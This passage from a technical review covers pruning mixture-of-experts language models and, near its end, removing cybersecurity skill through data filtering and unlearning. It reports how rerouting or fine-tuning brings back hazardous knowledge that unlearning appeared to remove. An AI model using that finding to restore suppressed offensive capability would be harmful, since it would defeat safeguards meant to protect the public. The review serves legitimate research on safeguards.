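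The results were almost pure noise. Jha computed importance scores separately from two halves of the trials, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.05. The top 64 of 256 experts in a layer, ranked once from each half, had 16.7 experts in common on average, while chance alone would give 64 × 64 / 256 = 16. A model built from this ranking produced degenerate text.

Jha takes this to mean that the effect of a single expert is too diffuse to measure practically. Another possible explanation is that the experiment relied on loss, which may not reveal damage to the model's ability to write code. Jha had already found that deleting a random half of the experts can improve perplexity on code while wrecking that ability.

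In a second check, Jha ran the intact Qwen model's solutions back through it and measured how much routing weight went to the experts deleted from the smallest version, which kept only a quarter of the model's experts. On average, the deleted experts received 49% to 60% of the weight. The small model still solved 78.7% of HumanEval+, so the remaining experts could take over much of the deleted experts' work.

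The small model's failures look more like a general loss of capacity than the loss of specific coding skills. If it had failed because particular problems needed particular deleted experts, those experts should have received much more weight on the problems it failed. They received only 1.0 percentage point more, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Experts also work in groups, which scores for single experts ignore. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, start from the square of the total contribution that a token loses. If experts i and j contribute aᵢ and aⱼ to the same token, deleting both gives

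(aᵢ + aⱼ)² = aᵢ² + aⱼ² + 2aᵢaⱼ

Suppose two experts each contribute 3 units. If they process different tokens, deleting both gives a squared loss of 9 on each token, or 18 in total. If they process the same token, the loss is (3 + 3)² = 36. The HOPE method therefore records the average product of contributions for every pair of experts and searches for the set to delete with the smallest sum of these products. Without the terms for pairs, it selects the same experts as REAP.

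Tseng's team compared HOPE and REAP on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of longer software tasks. With half the experts deleted, HOPE beat REAP by 2.8 points on average and by up to 6.1. Longer programming tasks seem to depend on combinations of experts, so even a good ranking of individual experts can miss part of what the model needs.

### Fewer experts or fewer bits?

A developer who needs a smaller model can also use quantization, which keeps all the experts but stores each parameter with fewer bits. Jha compared the two approaches on the Qwen model at similar file sizes.

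| Model | Size | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts, 8 bits | 19.8 GB | 89.6 | 72.8 |
| All experts, 3 bits | 17.1 GB | 89.0 | 77.5 |
| All experts, 2 bits, first version | 13.5 GB | 84.8 | 75.4 |
| Half the experts, 5 bits | 13.3 GB | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| All experts, 2 bits, second version | 13.0 GB | 89.6 | 73.0 |

Pruning offers little benefit if there is room for a 3-bit version of the full model. That version matched the larger 8-bit pruned model on HumanEval+ and beat it by 4.8 points on MBPP+. Jha suggests that the broader tasks in MBPP+ use more experts, so keeping every expert at low precision works better for them than keeping half the experts at higher precision.

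Below 3 bits, Jha recommends pruning. The evidence for this is weaker, because the pruned model was significantly better than only one of the two 2-bit versions, and only on HumanEval+. When Jha gave the models one chance to correct failed programs, a 2-bit version of the full model did as well as the 8-bit version. The 2-bit version solved 86.0% of all problems and the 8-bit version solved 85.8%.

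### What else can a coding model do?

Dong and colleagues report the test scores on other subjects that Jha's study lacks. They compared which experts DeepSeek-R1 uses for different subjects, and they also made smaller models by keeping only the half of its experts that scored highest for one subject. They computed these expert scores with EASY-EP, from 25 problems and the model's own answers. The table shows three of the smaller models' test scores, in percent.

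| Test | Intact model | Half kept for coding | Half kept for mathematics | Half kept for science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 63.3 | 61.1 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.1 | 38.0 | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 70.9 | 39.9 | 46.9 | 70.1 |
| Medical exams (USMLE) | 92.7 | 41.8 | 46.4 | 75.9 |
| Finance exams (FinanceIQ) | 82.1 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
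| Operating a computer (AgentBench-OS) | 40.5 | 16.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The coding model kept almost all of its programming ability but lost about half of its score in mathematics and more than half in medicine, so those two subjects rely on experts that programming mostly does not need.

The model pruned for science still scored 53.6% on programming, 85% of the intact model's score, although Dong and colleagues used no programming problems to choose its experts. A model with a random half of the experts scored only 21.0%. Much of what DeepSeek-R1 needs for programming must therefore be among the experts it also needs for science questions. When the team chose a single half of the experts for all six kinds of task, the model scored 57.6% on programming and 70.4% on science.

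These sets also depend on the kind of text used to select them. When the team selected experts using ordinary code from pre-training data instead of solved problems, the programming score was only 38.3%, and with general web text it was zero. Lasby and colleagues found a similar collapse in other models. DeepSeek-R1 writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, so using calibration text without them may delete experts that it needs for any difficult problem. Some of the losses in the table may come from such differences in format.

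### Deleting the coding experts instead

A subset of a general model's experts is enough for coding, but many of those experts also support other abilities, so deleting the whole subset would probably damage many of them. To isolate coding well enough to remove it alone, researchers would have to find a smaller subset that other abilities don't depend on.

Dong and colleagues came closest to testing whether coding can be isolated in whole experts. They deleted the experts that ranked in the top half of their layer for programming but not for mathematics or science. They did this twice, ranking the experts once by total routing weight and once with EASY-EP.

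| Experts deleted | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 77.1 | 70.9 |
| Code-only, by total routing weight | 55.7 | 78.7 | 71.7 |
| Code-only, by EASY-EP | 62.3 | 76.7 | 72.9 |

After the deletions, the model kept its mathematics and science abilities, but it also kept most of its coding ability. In the first version, the programming score fell by 7.6 points, to 88% of its original value. In the second, it fell by about one point, perhaps because the lists overlapped more and left fewer experts to delete. The deletions harmed coding more than mathematics and science, but the team had not found a separable subset of experts for coding.

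The design also makes selective damage likely, because it spares every expert that ranks high for mathematics or science. The team tested only these three subjects and did not delete random sets of experts of the same size for comparison.

Coding may survive partly because other experts compensate for the missing ones. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) describes a small-scale example with concepts such as religion and clock times. Removing one expert that the model normally used for a concept didn't reliably harm the model's handling of that concept more than removing a comparable expert did.

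Zhou and colleagues did destroy models' ability to code by deleting neurons, but they did not test the damaged models on anything else. Neither team has shown that a model can lose this ability and keep its others.

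## What does distributed capability mean for pruning a general-purpose model?

Someone who prunes a model for coding can delete any expert that coding doesn't need. A smaller general-purpose model is harder to make, because an expert that isn't needed for one ability may be essential to another. Dong and colleagues' coding model, for example, had poor medical scores.

### The calibration text decides what survives

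If the calibration text contains no arithmetic, a pruning method will delete the experts that only arithmetic needs.

*MoNE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) pruned five instruction-following models. It chose the experts to delete once using general pre-training text and once using 100 training problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems each pruned model solved.

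| Model | Intact | Pruned with general text | Pruned with GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 67.6 | 8.0 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 66.5 | 37.1 | 63.8 |
| Moonlight | 77.0 | 51.9 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 90.9 | 78.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 69.9 | 64.9 | 52.9 |

OLMoE lost nearly all or almost none of its mathematical ability, depending on the text used in pruning. Qwen2-57B is an exception that the team doesn't explain. Accuracy fell more on harder problems, and pruning with general text reduced Qwen3's MATH score from 46.9% to 9.9%.

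Calibrating on several kinds of text is the obvious remedy, but a fixed number of experts must then cover them all. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With half the experts deleted, adding general text to biomedical calibration text raised the average on general tests from 68.9% to 91.5% and lowered accuracy on medical questions by only half a point. With three quarters deleted, the general average rose from 38.7% to 59.7%, but medical accuracy fell from 66.5% to 56.3%. A broad mixture therefore does more harm to the specialist subject when too few experts remain to cover every subject.

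### How well can whole experts be chosen?

REAP's score, routing weight times output size, is an estimate of how much a layer's output would change if an expert disappeared. Suppose the router gives expert j a weight g, and the expert's output is fⱼ. After its deletion, some expert i takes its place with a weight g′, which is no larger than g because the router ranked expert i lower. Leaving aside the rescaling of the other weights, the change in the layer's output satisfies

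‖g fⱼ − g′ fᵢ‖ ≤ g (‖fⱼ‖ + ‖fᵢ‖)

The replacement varies from token to token, so its output size ‖fᵢ‖ is hard to account for. REAP therefore uses only the known part, g‖fⱼ‖.

Lasby and colleagues tested REAP on coding, mathematics, creative writing and multiple-choice questions. The table shows average scores, in percent, before and after they deleted half the experts in each of two models.

| Kind of test | Qwen3-30B-A3B, intact | Half deleted | GLM-4.5-Air, intact | Half deleted |
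|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 55.8 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 | 85.7 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| Creative writing | 81.1 | 71.8 | 83.9 | 75.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 72.1 | 50.3 | 74.7 | 55.4 |

These scores come from different pruned models, because the team used mathematical text to prune for mathematics and stories to prune for creative writing. The multiple-choice scores come from models pruned with code, but pruning with general web text instead improved them only slightly, so the choice of text accounts for little of the loss. Broad factual knowledge may need more of the experts than coding does.

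### Trimming every expert instead of deleting half of them

In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) propose keeping every expert and removing the least important neurons from each. They argue that an ability depends mainly on a few neurons in each of many experts, so deleting a whole expert discards important neurons along with useless ones.

They rank neurons by Fisher importance, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. For a parameter θ,

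F(θ) = average of (∂ log p / ∂θ)²

If θ changes by a small amount δ, the model's predictions shift roughly in proportion to F(θ)δ². Squaring the derivatives gives extra weight to parameters that matter a lot for some of the text. A parameter with derivatives of 0, 0 and 3 on three samples scores 3, while one with derivatives of 1, 1 and 1 scores 1, although both have the same average derivative. A neuron's score is the sum of F over the weights that lead into and out of it, divided by the length of a token's vector.

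Deleting a neuron is too large a change for the formula to predict the damage. He and colleagues tested the ranking by pruning Qwen1.5-MoE, an older model with 60 experts per layer. The table shows the model's scores, in percent, after they removed half of the routed experts' parameters by each of three methods.

| Test | Intact | Whole experts, by frequency | Whole experts, by Fisher importance | Half of each expert's neurons, by Fisher importance |
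|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35.9 | 1.9 | 18.0 | 35.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.6 | 0.0 | 12.9 | 21.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.3 | 26.3 | 37.9 | 50.3 |
| Chinese exams (CMMLU) | 60.7 | 43.1 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

Trimming also reduces the computation per token, whereas deleting whole experts doesn't, because the router still picks the same number of full-size experts for each token. The trimmed model ran 21% faster and needed 43% less memory.

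Removing neurons had a much smaller advantage over removing whole experts in newer models. On difficult mathematics and science tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 63.5% after the team removed half its neurons and 60.6% after they removed half its experts, both chosen by Fisher importance. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the averages were 75.8% and 75.2%. When the team chose which experts to remove by how often they were used, both models scored 2% or less. In these models, how the team chose what to remove mattered far more than whether they removed neurons or whole experts. The main comparison also leaves out REAP, which kept most of Qwen3-30B's mathematical ability while deleting whole experts.

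Trimming also doesn't protect abilities that are missing from the calibration text. The scores in the table come from calibration text that matched each kind of test. When the team calibrated on GSM8K alone, the trimmed Qwen1.5-MoE solved 35.0% of GSM8K but only 5.5% of HumanEval, slightly less than the 7.3% the model solved after they deleted whole experts by Fisher importance. Its MMLU score held up better, at 48.1%.

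### Twelve neurons and eight tests

He and colleagues also switched off 12 of the well over a million neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE, choosing those with the highest Fisher importance on GSM8K. The model's score fell from 35.9% to 0.8% on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and from 32.6% to 4.3% on HumanEval, a coding test, but only from 59.3% to 53.4% on MMLU. The neurons therefore don't seem to be specific to mathematics. The tests on which scores held up were mostly multiple-choice, where the model only has to produce one token.

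The team argues that these neurons keep attention stable during long answers. At each step, attention divides a total weight of one among the tokens so far, and when none of them is relevant, much of the weight goes to the first token. Without the 12 neurons, the first token's share fell by about 70% in the middle layers, and the model often produced echoes and garbled text. The 12 neurons had unusually strong activations, and the team didn't switch off others with equally strong activations, so the effect may not be specific to these 12. Either way, the experiment is better evidence about how the model produces text than about where it stores mathematics.

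In a second experiment, more relevant to general-purpose pruning, the team listed the most important half of the neurons for each of eight tests. Only 4.9% of the neurons were on all eight lists, and removing them reduced every score to nearly zero. Only 4.0% were on none of the lists, and removing those did little harm on most tests, though it cut the MATH score from 13.0% to 8.7%. If each list were an independent random half of the neurons, (½)⁸, or about 0.4%, would be on all eight lists and the same share would be on none.

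So 96% of the neurons rank in the top half for at least one of the eight tests. Because so few rank low on every test, removing half of the neurons means deleting many that rank highly on at least one. Pruning may still work, because neurons near the middle of a ranking may contribute little and change places when the sample of text changes.

### Choosing neurons for eleven domains at once

Zhou and colleagues, who had found that different subjects share only some of their most important neurons, turned this result into a pruning method. They scored every neuron separately on eleven kinds of text and tried two ways of combining the scores. With I as a neuron's score on one kind of text, and Z as the total of those scores in the layer, the two rules are

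sum rule = Σ I, and balanced rule = max (I / Z)

Suppose neuron A scores 10 on code and 0 on law, while neuron B scores 0 on code and 3 on law. The sum rule gives A 10 and B 3, so A ranks higher. If the layer's scores total 1,000 on code and 100 on law, the balanced rule divides each score by its domain's total and gives A 0.01 and B 0.03, so B ranks higher. Both rules compare all the neurons in a layer, so they can keep more neurons in one expert than in another.

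The team tested six models on 13 tasks and divided each score by the intact model's score. With 75% of the neurons left, the sum rule preserved 91% to 98% of performance on average. With half left, it preserved 83% to 88% in four models, but only 66% in GLM-4.7-Flash and 61% in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The comparison with REAP was mixed. With a quarter of the experts removed from GLM-4.7-Flash, the balanced rule averaged 71.9% on 11 tasks and REAP averaged 69.0%, compared with 74.7% for the intact model. Most of the difference came from knowledge tests. The balanced rule scored 69.4% on MMLU and 68.1% on CMMLU, while REAP scored 61.6% and 55.4%. But across all 13 tasks, the two methods kept practically the same share of the intact model's performance, at 95.6% and 95.7%. With half of the experts removed from Qwen3, REAP did clearly better, averaging 60.8% against 52.7% for the sum rule and 40.2% for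 the balanced rule.

These figures don't isolate the effect of pruning neurons instead of experts, because the calibration text also differed. Zhou and colleagues calibrated their own method on eleven kinds of text, including Chinese text and multiple-choice questions, but compared it with published REAP models whose developers had used different text. This difference could explain part of their method's lead on MMLU and CMMLU. The same problem affects its lead over Fisher importance, which they calibrated on only one task at a time.

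The team's own experiment shows how much the text can matter. With half of Qwen3's neurons left, they replaced the eleven kinds of text with five that required written answers. HumanEval rose from 0.6% to 63.4%, but performance on multiple-choice tasks fell from over 90% of the intact model's to 80%. At this size, the model apparently couldn't retain both coding and multiple-choice performance.

Pruning methods can also combine the two units. *TENP* (2026) describes a method that keeps a few important experts whole, with more of them in deeper layers, and trims neurons from the others. When it removed 40% of the routed experts' parameters, it worked best with 20% to 30% of the experts left whole.

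### Keeping one expert of each kind

A method that deletes whole experts can still be designed to keep a varied set. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mosaic Pruning* against keeping the group of experts that best reproduces a layer's output on general web text. Specialists add little on such text, so the group may consist of generalists with similar functions.

Their method first keeps a few generalists chosen that way. It then sorts the tokens of a varied text into clusters and measures how well each remaining expert, working alone, reproduces the layer's output on each cluster. It groups experts that do well and badly on the same clusters, and from each group it keeps the expert whose use is most concentrated on particular tokens.

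Models pruned with Mosaic Pruning scored an average of 7.24 points higher on general tests and 8.92 points higher on mathematics and programming than models pruned with the older method. The most striking difference was for Mixtral-8x7B pruned from eight experts per layer to four, which scored 71.3% on HumanEval after Mosaic Pruning and 1.2% after the older method.

That one result accounts for about half of the average gain in mathematics and programming. Across the other 15 comparisons, the gain averages about five points. The two methods also used different calibration text. When the team gave both the same varied text, Mosaic Pruning still scored higher on general tests, but they report no such check for programming. Protecting variety didn't always preserve programming ability. Qwen1.5-MoE solved only 3.0% of HumanEval after the team reduced its experts from 60 to 40 per layer.

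### Replacing an expert with its average

*Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) notes that after heavy pruning, most tokens keep only some of their usual experts and get substitutes for the rest. Deleting 64 of 128 experts at random from a layer that uses eight per token would leave only about 0.3% of tokens with all eight of their usual experts.

MoNE avoids substitute experts. The router still chooses among all the original experts, but when it picks a deleted one, the layer uses that expert's average output on the calibration text. This average is a constant vector of a few thousand numbers, which replaces the expert's millions of parameters.

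Replacing an expert with its average output works well when that output hardly varies. If one entry of the output is always 9, 10 or 11, a constant of 10 is wrong by at most 1. But if the entry is equally often −10 and 10, the average is 0, which has the same effect on that entry as removing the expert. MoNE therefore multiplies the spread of each expert's outputs by its average routing weight and replaces the experts with the lowest products.

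When MoNE replaced a quarter of the experts with constants, Qwen2-57B's average on nine short-answer tests fell only from 71.9% to 71.8%. OLMoE's fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, still 2.7 points better than the best competing method. With half the experts replaced, Qwen2-57B averaged 66.6% and OLMoE averaged 50.5%. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare MoNE with REAP. The constants can't restore abilities that the calibration text didn't cover, as OLMoE's collapse on GSM8K showed, because each constant is an expert's average output and contains no information about how that expert would respond to a particular problem.

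### Fluent summaries with wrong facts

Most of these studies score short answers, programs or solutions. Yamaguchi and colleagues also checked whether pruned models invent facts when they summarize medical research. They used 128 biomedical examples as calibration text, applied six pruning methods to four models, and had three other AI models judge whether each summary was faithful to its source.

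Pruning gpt-oss-20b reduced its reliability before it reduced the usual scores. When EASY-EP deleted 37.5% of the experts, 10.5% of the model's summaries of several research papers contained unsupported claims, and when it deleted half, 17.3% did. Yet with half its experts, the model kept 96.9% of its average performance on biomedical writing tasks. Its scores on two standard measures of summary quality, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, were very slightly higher than the intact model's. Both measure similarity to a reference text, and a summary can resemble the reference while getting an important fact wrong.

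Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.6-35B stayed about as reliable in biomedicine after the better pruning methods removed half their experts. The team suggests that models with many small experts tolerate pruning better than gpt-oss-20b, which has only 32 per layer. Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 128 per layer, is a partial counterexample. Its rate of unfaithful summaries rose from 20.1% to 44.7%, though its average performance on biomedical writing also fell, by 7.9%.

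Outside biomedicine, errors increased sooner. With 37.5% of its experts deleted, gpt-oss-20b invented facts in 11.1% of news summaries, compared with 1.3% when intact.

Subtle errors are also hard to catch. With only a quarter of its experts deleted, Qwen3 changed a measurement from nanograms to milligrams per milliliter, a millionfold error, and two of the three AI judges missed it. On 30 summaries that people also checked, the AI judges agreed with the human reviewers fairly well after moderate or heavy pruning, but no better than chance after light pruning. The light-pruning result is based on only eight summaries.

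### What to measure after pruning

Even a small cut can damage abilities that the calibration text did not cover, so anyone who prunes a general-purpose model should test those abilities first. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used biomedical text to choose an eighth of gpt-oss-20b's experts to delete, the model's performance on general tests fell by 32.4% on average.

Each ability also needs its own score, because a model can lose one entirely and still have a fairly high average. After MoNE replaced half of Moonlight's experts, the model's average on nine tests fell from 71.6% to 61.3%, but its MMLU score fell from 67.3% to 23.6%, slightly below what guessing would give.

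Tests of a pruned model should require it to write as well as to choose answers. Lasby and colleagues compared REAP, which deletes experts, with a method that merges similar experts by averaging their parameters. When each method halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B, merging scored higher on multiple-choice questions (54.2% against 50.3%) but much lower on coding (36.4% against 54.1%). Tasks that take several turns need a separate test. After REAP deleted half of Kimi-K2's experts, the model's average on short programming tests fell by less than a point, but its score for using software tools over several turns fell from 35.5% to 16.4%.

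Anyone testing a pruned model on summaries or reports should check the claims against the source and record the text's length. With three quarters of its experts deleted, Qwen3.6 wrote summaries averaging 97 words instead of 205. When judges compared these directly with the intact model's summaries, they blamed the pruned model for inventing facts less often than they had with half its experts deleted, probably because it made fewer claims. But the share of its summaries containing invented facts rose from 11.9% to 17.9%.

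Comparing the pruned model with a random deletion of the same size shows how much of the result is due to the pruning method. Deleting a random half of the experts reduced gpt-oss-20b's performance on biomedical writing tasks by 75.1%, but reduced Qwen3.6's by only 18.8%. A method that preserves 80% of Qwen3.6's performance on these tasks is no better than random deletion. Repeating the pruning with new samples of calibration text is also useful, because results can vary widely between samples. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests of mixed text with three quarters of the experts deleted, the general average of 59.7% had a standard deviation of 28.7 points over three samples.

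Finally, the tests should use the version that people will run. When the team stored the half-size Qwen3.6 model at 4 bits per parameter, its average score on general tests fell only from 68.9% to 67.6%, but the share of its news summaries with invented facts rose from 3.1% to 7.8%.

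## Can cybersecurity skill be removed from a trained model without harming its coding?

To remove hacking skill, a laboratory needs a separable subset of experts, one whose deletion stops the model from breaking into computer systems but leaves it able to write software. A developer who wants a small coding model has more freedom, because they can keep experts that other tasks also use. Dong and colleagues found no separable subset for coding in DeepSeek-R1. Hacking may be even harder to remove, because it overlaps with coding, which the laboratory wants to keep.

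### How much do hacking and coding overlap?

To find a security flaw, a model has to read code, predict how it handles unexpected input, know how operating systems and networks behave, and follow a plan over many steps. A model needs these abilities to fix ordinary bugs too, so deleting the experts that provide them would harm both kinds of work. At best, a laboratory could remove the abilities specific to hacking, such as knowledge of particular flaws and skill at exploiting them.

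CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested seven models from 2025 on two cybersecurity benchmarks and on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark. The table shows their scores in percent.

| Model | CVE-Bench (security) | Cybench (security) | SWE-bench Verified (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 63.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 | 56.2 |
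| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 25.4 |

Across these models, the coding score correlates at 0.88 with CVE-Bench and 0.74 with Cybench. Some of this is because better models tend to be better at everything, so the correlations don't show that hacking and coding use the same parts of a model. Models also rank somewhat differently on the two skills. For example, gpt-oss fixed fewer bugs than DeepSeek V3.1 but did better on both security tests.

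### Knowing about attacks and carrying them out

Most research on removing cybersecurity knowledge measures success with WMDP-Cyber, a test of hazardous knowledge with four answer options per question. If a model knows a fraction q of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = q + (1 − q)/4

Qwen1.5-MoE, which several of these studies use, scores about 42%, which corresponds to knowing only 23% of the answers. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured 57.6% for the much newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, equivalent to knowing 43% of the answers.

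WMDP-Cyber is a multiple-choice test, but other tests require the model to attack a target in a controlled environment. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, used two such tests on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot.

In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and tries to exploit it as fully as possible. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It did not reach the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can take over the target, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached it on 20 tasks on average.

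The other test simulated a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real networks could be harder to attack.

A model could do badly on WMDP-Cyber and still do well on tests like these, because if it has forgotten a fact about some software, it may be able to find it in the documentation or work it out from the code.

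The opposite can happen too, because a long attack can fail at any step. If a model has a 98% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps and can't retry, it has a 52% chance (0.98³²) of completing the attack. At 95% per step, that chance drops to 19%, even if the model hasn't forgotten any facts about security. Pruning that makes a model slightly less reliable at everything could therefore look like a successful removal of hacking skill.

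Kimi K3 is much better at coding than its exploit results might suggest. NVIDIA lists scores of 67.5% on DeepSWE and 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, two coding tests. The Decoder's article *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model mostly on outputs from Anthropic's Claude on subjects such as general knowledge and programming. This is a guess based partly on an accusation by a US official. If it is right, some of the skill needed for advanced attacks doesn't come automatically with coding and depends on what a model is trained on.

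### Removing security material from the training data

Moonshot tried to limit that practice in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed security material it had noticed in two phases of training. These were mid-training, in which a model learns from more carefully selected text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

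The Indian Express reports that the model then scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the removal. The failure rate therefore doubled, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five. According to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026), Moonshot also concedes that the model can still identify security flaws.

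This is the closest large-scale comparison to removing hacking skill from a model, but Moonshot changed the training data rather than the experts. We can therefore learn from the result how much the skill depends on the removed material, but not where a model stores the skill.

The drop may have been modest because hacking depends mostly on general coding ability, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor on the security test, so other improvements in training raised its hacking skill by more than the filter lowered it. We would expect this if improving a model's coding also improves its hacking.

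The filter may also have been incomplete. The News International mentions filtering only in the two later phases of training, so the model may already have learned a lot about security in pre-training, the first and largest phase. Ordinary programming text, such as bug reports and software updates, also discusses security flaws. A filter strict enough to catch all of this would remove material that the model needs for coding.

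Or the test may have been too easy to reveal the full loss. The unfiltered version solves 90.5% of the tasks, so many of them are probably easy enough for a less skilled model to solve too. The two versions might differ much more on a harder test such as ExploitBench.

These explanations could both be true, and the two scores can't distinguish between them. The scores also don't show whether the filter reduced only cybersecurity skill. If it had also doubled the failure rate on coding tests, it would have made the model worse at programming in general. Moonshot says it retained general coding skills, and Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) lists better coding among Moonshot's aims, but neither Mint nor The Indian Express gives coding scores for the two versions.

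Ding and Anderson report in Business Standard that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection excluded malware and collections of exploits from its model's training data. The report rates the model's ability to attack systems on its own as competent but clearly bounded. Reflection also trained the model to refuse harmful requests, so the rating doesn't show how much the filtering limited this ability.

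### Changing a single expert

Researchers use unlearning on models that have finished training, because filtering the training data can no longer help. Unlearning means training the model further so that it does badly on text about the unwanted subject but still does well on other text.

Trying to remove cybersecurity skill from a mixture-of-experts model can damage the wrong experts. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, found that as unlearning went on, the router sent hazardous text to experts that had rarely processed it before. Unlearning then damaged those experts, which the model needed for other subjects, and missed the ones that originally handled the text. Freezing the router didn't prevent this, because changes in one layer alter the vectors that the next layer's router receives.

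Their method, SEUF, was an early attempt to confine unlearning to selected experts. It runs hazardous text through the model, computes each expert's average routing weight, and picks the single expert with the highest average. It then trains only that expert and its row in the router. During this training, an additional penalty encourages the router to keep choosing the expert:

penalty = ‖g − a‖²

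Here g is the list of routing weights in that layer, and a is a list with 1 for the selected expert and 0 for the others. SEUF changes the selected expert but doesn't delete it.

The team combined SEUF with several unlearning methods, including RMU, which scrambles the model's internal vectors on hazardous text. If v is the vector for a token at some layer and v₀ is the vector it had before unlearning, RMU minimizes

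‖v − cu‖² on hazardous text, plus α‖v − v₀‖² on other text

where u is a random direction, c sets how far to push the vector, and α sets how strongly to protect other text. The table shows accuracy in percent. A successful method would bring WMDP-Cyber down to 25% and leave MMLU unchanged.

| What RMU changed | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP-Cyber | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP-Cyber | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
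|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| All experts in three layers | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| The expert SEUF selected | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| A random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

Changing just one expert reduced Qwen1.5-MoE's WMDP-Cyber score to the level of guessing, and lowered its MMLU score much less than ordinary RMU did. This doesn't mean that the expert contained the model's knowledge of cybersecurity, because in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, changing a random expert lowered the WMDP-Cyber score slightly more than changing the selected one, although it also lowered the MMLU score more.

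A likely reason is that RMU trains the expert to push vectors in a meaningless direction, which can disrupt the later layers regardless of what those layers contain. Deleting the expert would remove only its own contribution, so an expert that works well for unlearning may be a poor choice for deletion.

### What the other experts still contain

Zhuang and colleagues found that unlearning one expert preserved more general ability than unlearning three or six. Two 2026 studies argue that unlearning only one expert is not enough, because several experts contribute to the unwanted knowledge.

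In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) select every expert that the router uses unusually often on hazardous text. They also identify a reason unlearning harms such experts. If 40% of hazardous tokens reach an expert but only 5% of ordinary tokens do, the training signal to forget has eight times the weight of the signal to preserve, all else being equal. Their method, TRACE, therefore gives more weight to the ordinary tokens that reach the selected experts.

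On Qwen1.5-MoE, TRACE lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 42.4% to 27.5%, while MMLU fell from 59.5% to 58.2%. SEUF lowered WMDP-Cyber slightly further, to 25.5%, but reduced MMLU to 49.2%. Most of TRACE's advantage on MMLU came from selecting several experts, since its MMLU score was already 57.3% without the extra weighting.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, tested whether unlearning had removed the knowledge. They sent hazardous questions through the experts that the model had used for those questions before unlearning. This rerouting raised accuracy from 26% to 37% after ordinary unlearning and from 25% to 33% after SEUF, so some of the knowledge had remained in experts that the router no longer selected.

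GRIP reduces this problem by restricting changes to the router while allowing all the experts to change. For ordinary text that originally used expert j, the change Δ in that expert's router row must satisfy

Δ · x = 0

for each token vector x. The expert's score on that text then stays the same, so unlearning has to change the experts themselves instead of redirecting tokens. With GRIP, the same check raised accuracy only from 24% to 27%.

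Further training can also bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. Jin and colleagues used RMU to lower Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's WMDP-Cyber score to 27.5%, but the score rose to 40.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. This matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune.

### Can the altered models still code?

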